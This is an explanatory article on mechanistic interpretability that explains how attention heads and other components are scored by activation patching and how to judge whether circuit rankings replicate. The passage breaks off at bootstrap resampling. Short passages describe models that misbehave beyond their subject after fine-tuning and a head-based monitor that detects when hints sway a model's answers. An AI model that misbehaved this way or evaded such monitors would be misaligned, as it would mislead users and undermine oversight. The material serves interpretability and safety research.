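# Deciding whether the important components found inside a neural network have replicated

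## What is being replicated when researchers rank a model's components

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers in this field often conclude that a few parts carry out a particular behaviour. To identify those parts, they alter the network's parts one at a time, measure how much the behaviour changes, and rank the parts by the size of the change. When another team, or the same team with new data, repeats the procedure and finds much the same parts at the top, it reports that the result replicated. Whether it did depends on what the ranking measures and what the team meant by "the same".

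### Transformers, heads and neurons

A neural network is a set of simple numerical units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights. Most current language models are a type of network called a transformer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers for people outside the field. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own contribution. A last step converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

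Each layer contains attention heads and a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons, each of which combines its inputs into a single number.

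A component is any part of a model that a researcher can score separately: a head, a neuron, a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a separate tool extracts) or an edge (a connection between parts). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined newer models, which have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

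### How a component gets its score

The basic method is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activity of its components. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's activity with the value saved from the Louvre run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the swap for every other component of interest.

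The importance score puts a number on the movement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it, in slightly simplified form, as

$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where *x* is the clean input, *x′* the altered one, *M_e* the activity of component *e*, and *Y* some measure of the output. The second term is just the untouched clean run.

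A common choice for *Y* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary" rather than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average difference of 3.56 logits for GPT-2 small on sentences of this kind. If patching one head reduced that to 2.66, the head would score −0.90. Researchers average such scores over many pairs of prompts and usually rank components by absolute value, so a component that works against the behaviour still counts as important.

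The score also depends on things other than the component, such as how researchers alter the prompt. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, changed only the second "John" to a third name. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had Mary do the giving, which reverses the right answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the altered input largely defines the task. On that view, the first three papers measured somewhat different things, although they studied nominally the same behaviour.

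The direction of the swap also matters. Putting altered activity into a clean run finds components that the behaviour needs, while putting clean activity into an altered run finds components that are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two heads that back each other up. Knocking out either one changes nothing, so the first test misses both, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

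A score also describes a head's effect when the rest of the network is unchanged. Suppose patching head X moves the output by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that X might contribute a different amount once an earlier head changes, and that patching one head at a time generally cannot detect this. They then tested one connection in GPT-2 small directly, and the later head's effect shifted by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. So a head's effect can stay nearly the same when an earlier head changes, but they tested this on only one connection and call the result exploratory.

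Exact patching is slow because every component needs its own run of the model for every pair of prompts, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Most large studies therefore estimate the scores. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the difference in activity between the two prompts by a gradient, the rate at which the output measure responds to a tiny change in that activity. EAP scores every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass.

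The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation and can be poor. On a small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP scores and exact patching scores (R² = 0.27), though EAP recovered previously published circuits better than an older automated method on two of three tasks. The gradient can also be close to zero at the clean input even when a full swap would change the output a lot. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the line between the altered and clean inputs.

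The choice of estimator can change which components rank as important. Li and Subramani scored the same models on the same tasks with EAP-IG and with another estimator, relevance patching. The sets of heads and MLP blocks that the two methods selected had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). EAP-IG's selections for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

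### From scores to a published claim

Once every component has a score, the researcher ranks the components and keeps the *k* highest, called the top-*k* set. A circuit is a small set of components, often with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a behaviour. Automated studies mostly select circuits by ranking components and keeping the top *k*, but Wang and colleagues traced theirs backwards from the output by hand and arrived at 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task.

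In this invented example, a team ranks a model's eight heads, A to H, in two runs. A run is one complete execution of the procedure, from data to ranking. Run 1 scores the heads on one sample of prompts, and run 2 scores them on a fresh sample. The scores are absolute values.

| Head | Run 1 score | Run 1 rank | Run 2 score | Run 2 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 |
| B | 0.62 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
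| C | 0.41 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| D | 0.38 | 4 | 0.33 | 3 |
| E | 0.12 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |
| F | 0.07 | 6 | 0.04 | 7 |
| G | 0.05 | 7 | 0.09 | 6 |
| H | 0.02 | 8 | 0.03 | 8 |

With *k* = 4, both runs select A, B, C and D, and the team can report that the circuit replicated perfectly. With *k* = 3, run 1 selects A, B and C while run 2 selects A, B and D, so one of the three components does not replicate. The model is the same in both cases. The results differ because C and D have nearly equal scores in both runs, and a cutoff at three happens to fall between them.

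*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three copies of one base model, each fine-tuned on a different subject (medicine, finance or sports), which left it misbehaving beyond that subject. The study ranked 368 heads in each copy. Three heads made the top five in all three copies, and each pair of copies shared seven of their top ten. Transplanting the activity of the five selected heads into the base model pushed it towards the misbehaviour roughly 6 to 17 times as far as transplanting that of a random set of heads. This is decent evidence that the selected heads matter, although the comparison used only one random set. The overlap between copies is harder to interpret, because all three started from the same weights and may have inherited the shared heads from them.

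### Three things "replicated" can mean

A report that a circuit replicated may be answering any of three questions.

**Do the same components appear?** This is a question about membership, and in the invented example the answer changes with *k*. When both runs analyse one set of weights, "the same head" is the head at the same address. If a team retrains the network from a new seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights), the address no longer shows which heads correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both networks.

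A retrained network may not contain a close counterpart to a given component. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many copies of small transformers from different seeds and searched each copy for the head whose attention pattern best matched that of a given head in the original. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best match fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5.

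Two runs can select the same components but give them different importance scores. In run 1, head A scores about one and a half times as high as head B, and in run 2 it scores lower than B. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a list of heads to inspect, but it means that a claim that A is the main driver of the behaviour has not replicated.

An importance score records how much the output changed, but not what the component was doing. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 6 of layer 2 in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked the head on 150 ordinary text samples and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. A second team could find this head near the top of its own ranking and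 still have no evidence for the label.

Conversely, different components can do the same work. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through training and saw individual heads lose a function and others take it over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a case within a single model, which must track which object is in which box. The model uses largely different heads depending on whether the prompt describes the contents or says that someone put an object in. One group had little overlap between the two kinds of prompt, but swapping activity between the prompts showed that the heads serve a similar function.

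Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, separate the questions with unusual care. They compared how three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which had further training to follow requests, respond when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. The overlap between the base and tuned versions was high for the top ten heads, at 0.67 to 0.82, and the rankings correlated strongly. Overlap in the top fifty edges was lower, at 0.39 to 0.61. Two or three heads per model family switched roles between following the prompt and following memory. Suppressing the main prompt-following heads had the predicted effect in both versions, though the effect was smaller after tuning. It is fair to summarize these results as showing the same heads in both versions, but claiming that the circuit is the same requires further argument.

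Some authors claim less. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports experiments that ablate attention heads (switch them off to see what changes), first in GPT-2 small and then in a smaller relative, DistilGPT2. The important heads were in different positions in the second model. The study concludes that its protocol worked again, but explicitly makes no claim that any head plays the same role in both models.

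### Why the difference matters

Practical tools target specific components. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the attention in a few chosen heads to detect when a hint is swaying a model's answer. Choosing the heads helped a lot in Gemma-2-2b, where the monitor separated such cases almost perfectly, scoring 0.985 and 0.998 on two kinds of hint not used to choose the heads. In Llama-3.1-8B the choice made almost no difference, as two chosen heads scored 0.869 and a probe reading random heads scored 0.868.

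A monitor carried from a base model to its tuned version depends on the heads performing the same functions in both. Pandere and colleagues expect such tools to transfer directly because the circuit remains after tuning. This is plausible, but they infer it from overlap and ablation, and a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would also need the signal to be similarly strong in the tuned model.

An engineer who edits a circuit to change one behaviour assumes that the circuit is specific to that behaviour. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur reliably across examples of a task. Yet with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. Components can therefore replicate because they matter across tasks. Méloux and colleagues warn that when circuits are used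 for auditing, unstable ones can give regulators and developers unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

### The order of work

To check a claim of replication, a researcher first lists what differs between the runs (weights, prompts, scoring method) and determines which component in one run corresponds to which in the other. Before comparing the rankings, the researcher also repeats the analysis on a single model, because importance scores vary from prompt to prompt, and a ranking that changes when the same model is reanalyzed cannot closely match one from another run.

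After that, researchers can compare the runs. Top-*k* overlap compares the selected sets, rank-biased overlap compares whole rankings, and intraclass correlation compares the scores themselves. Researchers then need to compare the result with a null baseline, which is the agreement that a stated kind of chance would have produced, and check for tied scores, convenient cut-offs and shared data that could have inflated it. If the agreement holds up against these checks, experiments can test whether the shared components have the same function. Researchers need those results before they can choose the statistic that fits the claim and give a verdict.

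## Stating what differs between the runs and matching their components

Researchers usually identify a head by its address, such as "layer 9, head 6". An address refers to the same head in two runs only if the two models are related in certain ways, so finding the same address near the top of both rankings does not by itself show that the result replicated. The table lists the common kinds of comparison, from the closest to the most distant.

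| Comparison | What changes | Does "layer 9, head 6" name the same head? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new data | The prompts | Yes |
| Same weights, another team | Prompts, code and scoring choices | Yes, if both teams number heads the same way |
| A model and its fine-tuned version | The weights, from a shared trained starting point | Usually |
| Same design, retrained from a new seed | All the weights | No, though the layer number keeps some meaning |
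| A different architecture | The weights and the number of layers and heads | No |

### Two analyses of the same weights

When both runs analyse the same weights, any disagreement comes from the data or the method, and it can be large. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked the heads of Pythia-410M separately for individual samples of one copying task and kept the top 16 for each sample. Across eight trained copies of the model, these top-16 sets had between 2 and 10 heads in common. For most copies, this was far more than random sets would share.

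A second team brings its own code and conventions, including how it numbers heads. Most interpretability software counts from zero, so L10H7 in GPT-2 small is the eighth head of the eleventh layer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the seventh head in the tenth layer. A reader who took this literally would look up L9H6, which the paper lists among the heads that push the model's answer in the opposite direction.

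Both heads come from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", for example, the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". The paper reported that a few heads largely determine which answer the model gives. In GPT-2 small, multiplying L10H7 and L11H10's attention to the false word by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%.

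Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the analysis on the two models that Ortu and colleagues had used, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. The original paper says the model gets the fact right on every prompt when nothing contradicts it, but they found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met this condition. After they removed the prompts that didn't, the main findings about heads held up in both models. The same change to the same two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

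Campregher and colleagues also reproduced most of the original results, and found that changing random heads in the same layers did not have this effect. The two reproductions are less independent than they look, because the teams were both at the University of Amsterdam, shared an author, and each adapted the original code and prompts. Their agreement is good evidence that the published procedure gives the published result, but weaker evidence that a team writing its own code and prompts would find the same heads.

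Two teams can study the same weights on nominally the same task and still rank the heads differently because their prompts cover a different mix of subjects. In 62% of the original GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject and found that boosting the two heads made factual answers win in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. In less common categories, the most influential heads also differed slightly from the original ones. Campregher and colleagues found a more extreme case in Pythia-6.9B. Head L24H5 favours the false word when the answer is a place and the fact when it is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so a ranking based on the average would miss it.

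### A model and its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights that earlier training set. It doesn't reorder the attention heads, so each head keeps the same layer and index, but it could change what a head does.

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested how well induction heads stay in place. An induction head helps a model continue repeated patterns, for example by predicting "c" after "b" if "a b c" appeared earlier. They trained a 12-layer model with 144 heads on 100 million words of English. They then replaced everything tied to its vocabulary and trained three copies further, with different random seeds for the new vocabulary weights and the order of the data. The copies' sets of induction heads had an average Jaccard index (shared members divided by all members) of 0.83. The induction heads shared by all three copies were exactly the original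 model's.

They also ran the experiment without the first stage of training. The three copies again started from identical weights in the body of the network, but these were now random. The copies formed twelve induction heads in total, at twelve different addresses, for a Jaccard index of 0.00. (Placing four heads at random in each copy would give about 0.01.) The heads therefore had to exist before the copies diverged for their addresses to stay aligned, and identical starting weights were not enough.

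The experiment used one small design and three seeds per condition, but the contrast is very large. Replacing the vocabulary is a harsher change than ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably preserves addresses at least as well. This fits the high overlap that Pandere and colleagues found between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. But a tuned model inherits its heads from the base model, so this overlap is weak evidence about whether training a new model would produce the same heads.

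### Why head numbers are arbitrary after retraining

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads. With *h* heads, its output for an input *X* is

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} A_i(X)\, X\, W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$$

where *A_i(X)* is head *i*'s attention pattern, a table of how much each token attends to each earlier one, and the two weight matrices *W* determine what the head copies and where it writes the result. The order of a sum makes no difference. If someone swaps all the weights of head 3 with those of head 6, the layer computes exactly the same function. This property is called permutation symmetry.

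Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, argue that reordering a layer's heads or an MLP's neurons doesn't change what the model computes. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this still holds for heads in models with rotary position encoding, the way of representing word order that Llama and most other recent models use. *LEMON* (2026) points out that the order can differ from layer to layer, and that in models where groups of heads share some of their weights, heads can be reordered only within each group.

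Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads. Suppose a researcher randomly shuffles the heads within every layer and compares the shuffled network with the original. If the ten most important heads are in ten different layers, each has a 1 in 12 chance of keeping its number, so on average only 0.83 of the ten will match. Judging by head numbers, the researcher would conclude that almost nothing had replicated, even though the two networks compute the same thing. Low overlap in head numbers between independently trained models is therefore no evidence that they work differently.

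A layer's number keeps some meaning after retraining, because each layer works on what the previous layers produced, and swapping two of them generally changes the result. But a component may not reappear in the same layer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small models on sequences of brackets and found the key attention step in layer 1. One additional seed reached similar accuracy on long-distance brackets but performed that step in layer 0, where a search restricted to layer 1 would have missed it.

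### Matching heads by their attention patterns

If addresses don't correspond, researchers have to pair up heads by what they do. In the largest study of this kind for attention heads, Bali and colleagues trained 26 architectures from scratch. Twenty-four of them combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. The other two are GPT-2 small trained with each algorithm. The researchers trained 50 copies of each smaller architecture and 5 of each GPT-2 small version, changing the seed that sets the starting weights.

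The researchers compare attention patterns, which are convenient because their rows and columns stand for positions in the text, and these mean the same thing in every copy. They choose one copy, *m*, as the anchor and calculate a stability score for each of its heads in four steps.

1. For a prompt *p*, write out the attention pattern of head *i* in the anchor as one long list of numbers, *a_i(p)*, and do the same for head *j* in another copy *n*, giving *b_j(p)*. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the heads never attend to the same place:

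$$s_{ij}(p) = \frac{a_i(p) \cdot b_j(p)}{\lVert a_i(p) \rVert \, \lVert b_j(p) \rVert}$$

2. Average this over the set of prompts *P*, which has 100 members:

$$\bar{s}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} s_{ij}(p)$$

3. Compare head *i* with every head in the same layer of copy *n* and keep the highest value:

$$s_i^{(n)} = \max_j \bar{s}_{ij}$$

4. Average over the other *N* − 1 copies:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} s_i^{(n)}$$

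A layer's stability is the average of *S_i* over its heads. In the eight-layer model, which had eight heads per layer, this score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer was generally near the middle in the 8- and 12-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When a head could match any head in any layer, most of the best matches still came from a similar depth, though less consistently for the middle layers.

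AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. In this study, the Adam runs used no weight decay and the AdamW runs used 0.1. With AdamW, stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, while the models' ability to predict text usually changed little. The evidence is clearer for the smaller models, because the two versions of GPT-2 small also had different learning rates (0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW). Weight decay may therefore not fully explain the result for GPT-2 small.

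The researchers tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer models. They report correlations of −1 for seven of the eight two-layer models, but these carry little information because any two points lie on a straight line.

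### How much similarity the search produces

Step 3 keeps the highest of several similarity scores, which tends to be high even when no candidate is a real counterpart. If the similarities between unrelated heads were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 8 would be on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 16 about 1.8 and the highest of 64 about 2.3. With a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a head with no counterpart would score on average about 0.54 against the 8 heads of one layer and 0.63 against all 64 heads of an eight-layer model. Real similarities are neither normal nor independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

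Bali and colleagues recognize part of this problem, saying that searching all layers gives slightly higher stability "simply due to the larger candidate pool". But they don't estimate what the same search would find among unrelated heads, which would serve as a null. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether 0.70 is a good match or close to chance. It is also harder to compare models that have 8 heads per layer with models that have 16, which offer twice as many candidates.

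The dip in the middle layers might reflect how similar unrelated heads are, but not the number of candidates, because every layer of a given model has the same number of heads. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single model and found that they resemble one another most in the early and late layers and are most distinctive in the middle. In a layer where all the heads look alike, any head will have a close match in another copy. A score of 1.0 in layer 1 could therefore mean that each head has a stable counterpart, or just that the heads in that layer are nearly interchangeable. A useful check would be to compare each head's best match in another copy with its best match among the other heads in its own layer. If the two are about equally close, the method has not identified a particular head.

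Prompt length also affects the baseline. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may come from how similarity is calculated. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree on it, and this agreement counts for less in a longer prompt. Suppose each later token attends only to itself in one head and only to the previous token in another. The two heads agree only on the first token, so their cosine similarity is 0.2 on a five-token prompt and 0.02 on a fifty-token one.

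Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, had already dealt with the search problem for neurons. They compared copies of GPT-2 trained from five seeds and found, for each neuron in one copy, the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of themselves. Their "excess correlation" is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the set *M* of other copies:

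$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij} \right)$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation with a real neuron and *ρ̄* the correlation with a random mixture. Both searches have the same number of candidates, so subtracting *ρ̄* from *ρ* removes most of the inflation. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.27%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, but the excess at least shows how far a neuron's correlation exceeds what the same search finds among random mixtures. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later used the same subtraction to follow five copies of GPT-2 small through training. A similar baseline for heads would make the stability scores much easier to interpret.

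### One-to-one matching

Another weakness of taking each head's best match is that several heads can end up with the same partner. In this invented example, heads A, B and C come from one model and X, Y and Z from another.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

All three heads in the first model match best with X, with an average similarity of 0.75. But this leaves Y and Z unmatched, and X can't be the individual counterpart of three different heads. One-to-one matching uses each head only once and maximizes the total similarity. The best pairing here is A with Y, B with X and C with Z, with an average similarity of 0.62. X is paired with B rather than A because matching B with a different head would reduce the total more. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility.

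Researchers who merge separately trained models already match heads in this way. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) pairs heads by the correlations between their activity. Li and Shen describe a method that compares weights. For each head, it computes the product of the query and key matrices, which determines where the head attends, and the product of the value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes. It compares these products because the individual matrices can change while their products stay the same. Before the comparison, it also has to rotate one model's internal coordinates to line up with the other's, which isn't necessary when comparing attention patterns.

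Bali and colleagues say that their procedure makes Hungarian matching unnecessary. They are right about reordering, because a maximum over all the heads in a layer doesn't depend on their order, but several heads can still share a partner. Claiming that each head has its own counterpart therefore requires one-to-one matching.

One-to-one matching also needs a baseline, because it selects the best of many possible pairings (40,320 if each model has eight heads). It gives every head a partner even when no good one exists, so researchers need to set a minimum similarity. It also works badly when two heads in one model share a job that a single head does in the other.

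### Features that depend on the seed of the analysis

The address of a learned feature may not identify the same feature in another run, even when the model's weights stay the same. The usual tool for extracting features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder has its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an autoencoder's features doesn't change what it computes, so "feature 1,024" in one run has no special relation to feature 1,024 in the next.

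Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed for the starting weights. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it contributes. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the runs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

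The share was essentially unchanged when Paulo and Belrose switched matching methods and let each feature take its nearest neighbour. Searching for the best match inflates similarity only slightly here. In 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia-160M's internal vectors, the best of 32,000 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.15 to a given feature, far below 0.7. Inflation is a much bigger concern for attention patterns, because unrelated heads can already look fairly similar.

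Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all as noise. An older type of autoencoder was more stable across seeds, so the percentages depend on the autoencoder's design.

The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on the smallest sample reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference did. Ghosh and colleagues also note that the encoder and decoder matchings can pair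 the same two features even when those features are not very similar, so reporting that the matchings agree is a weaker claim than reporting that the features are similar.

### Timing and position in retrained models

A claim about retrained models need not be about individual heads. Trott distinguishes five ways components of two models might correspond: what they do, when they form during training, where they are, how they interact with other components, and how their weights are arranged. He tested two of these, timing and position, on previous-token heads. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For each head, he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it, excluding the first token of each sentence because no token precedes it.

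The highest score in each model rose at about the same time, around training step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The positions of the strongest previous-token heads were less consistent. In the smallest model, these heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their positions agreed little between sizes.

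The result on timing is convincing mainly because the rise happens at a similar step in every model. The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that start low, climb once and level off will correlate strongly. The score also follows the best head in each model, which may change during training. The higher peaks in larger models could partly result from having more heads to choose from. Trott did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions, so his findings concern only attention patterns.

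### A different architecture

When two models have different architectures, a head's address in one may not exist in the other. Dotsinski and colleagues extended their study to Llama 3.1 8B, where the head that most favoured the false word was L27H20. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so it has no head at that address. A team comparing these models can instead try to replicate a more general claim, such as that a few specialized heads determine whether the model outputs the fact or the false word.

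That claim was poorly supported in Llama. Only one head clearly favoured the false word, and the heads favouring the fact were more spread out. Switching off that head, or multiplying by five the relevant attention of the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The equivalent change in GPT-2 small had raised them from 5% to 46%.

Dotsinski and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak result in Llama. Llama may spread the work over more heads, or their scoring method may have missed the important ones. The method applies the model's last step to activity from earlier layers, as if each layer were already producing an answer. In Llama it found almost nothing in the first 15 layers, then a jump in the last layer that accounted for about half of the final score. They cite other work suggesting that the method is unreliable for larger models. The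 result therefore shows only that this method failed to find specialized heads in Llama, and another method might find them.

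## Measuring how stable the ranking is within one model

A researcher who analyses one model twice, with new prompts the second time, rarely gets exactly the same ranking. The agreement between the two rankings is the repeat ceiling, and it limits what a comparison between models can show. Suppose two analyses of one model share 14 of their top 20 heads on average, and a second model shares 13 with the first. This is little sign of a difference between the models, because even an exact copy of the first model would share only about 14. Without knowing the repeat ceiling, a reader might conclude that about a third of the important heads had changed.

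### How often two components swap places

An importance score is an average over prompts, so it has a sampling error. The standard error, *s*, is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, which is the average over all the prompts that the researcher might have drawn. Suppose two components have true scores that differ by *d*, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same *s*. The variances of the two errors add up, so the measured gap has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of *s*√2. A run puts the components in the wrong order if the measured gap falls below zero, which has probability

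$$q = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. Two runs disagree about the order if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).

| True gap | One run has the wrong order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5*s* | 36% | 46% |
| *s* | 24% | 36% |
| 2*s* | 8% | 14% |
| 3*s* | 2% | 3% |

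When the gap between two components' scores equals one standard error, two runs order the pair differently more than a third of the time. With ten separate pairs this close, two runs would order all ten the same way only about 1% of the time. Only swaps across the cutoff change a top-*k* set.

The errors are often correlated, because both scores come from the same prompts. A prompt that brings out the behaviour strongly may raise both scores. If the correlation is *r*, the standard deviation of the measured gap is *s*√(2(1 − *r*)), so a positive correlation makes swaps rarer. Researchers can avoid estimating *r* by subtracting one component's score from the other's on each prompt and calculating the standard error of those differences.

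More prompts make *s* smaller. If a component's score has a standard deviation of σ from prompt to prompt, then *n* independent prompts give *s* = σ/√*n*. Suppose two heads have true scores of 0.40 and 0.38, each with a σ of 0.20. With 100 prompts, *s* is 0.02, equal to the gap between the true scores, and two runs rank the heads in opposite orders 36% of the time. With 400 prompts this falls to 14%, and with 900 to 3%.

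This formula is too optimistic when many prompts come from a few templates, such as "When X and Y went to the store". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

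With *T* templates and *m* prompts from each, the standard error is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Tm}}$$

where σ_B is the spread between templates and σ_W the spread within one. Suppose these are 0.12 and 0.16, which again gives a total spread of 0.20. Five templates with 20 prompts each give an *s* of 0.056, almost three times the 0.02 that 100 independent prompts would give. Using 200 prompts per template only reduces it to 0.054, whereas 50 templates with 20 prompts each reduce it to 0.018. If both runs use the same five templates, most of this error is also the same in both, so the runs can agree closely and still be far from the true ranking.

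Cancer researchers had a similar problem when they ranked genes by how well their activity predicted patients' outcomes. Different teams' lists had few genes in common, and in 2006 Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a stable list would take thousands of samples. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, merged eight breast cancer datasets into one of 1,372 samples and developed lists from subsets of different sizes. The overlap between independently developed lists rose steadily with sample size, but averaged only 16.56% with 600 samples. Yet with only 300 samples, the lists' predictions agreed for up to 94.61% of patients. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can often generate thousands of prompts easily.

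### Resampling the prompts

A researcher with only one set of prompts can estimate the sampling error with a bootstrap, which treats that set as a stand-in for all possible prompts.

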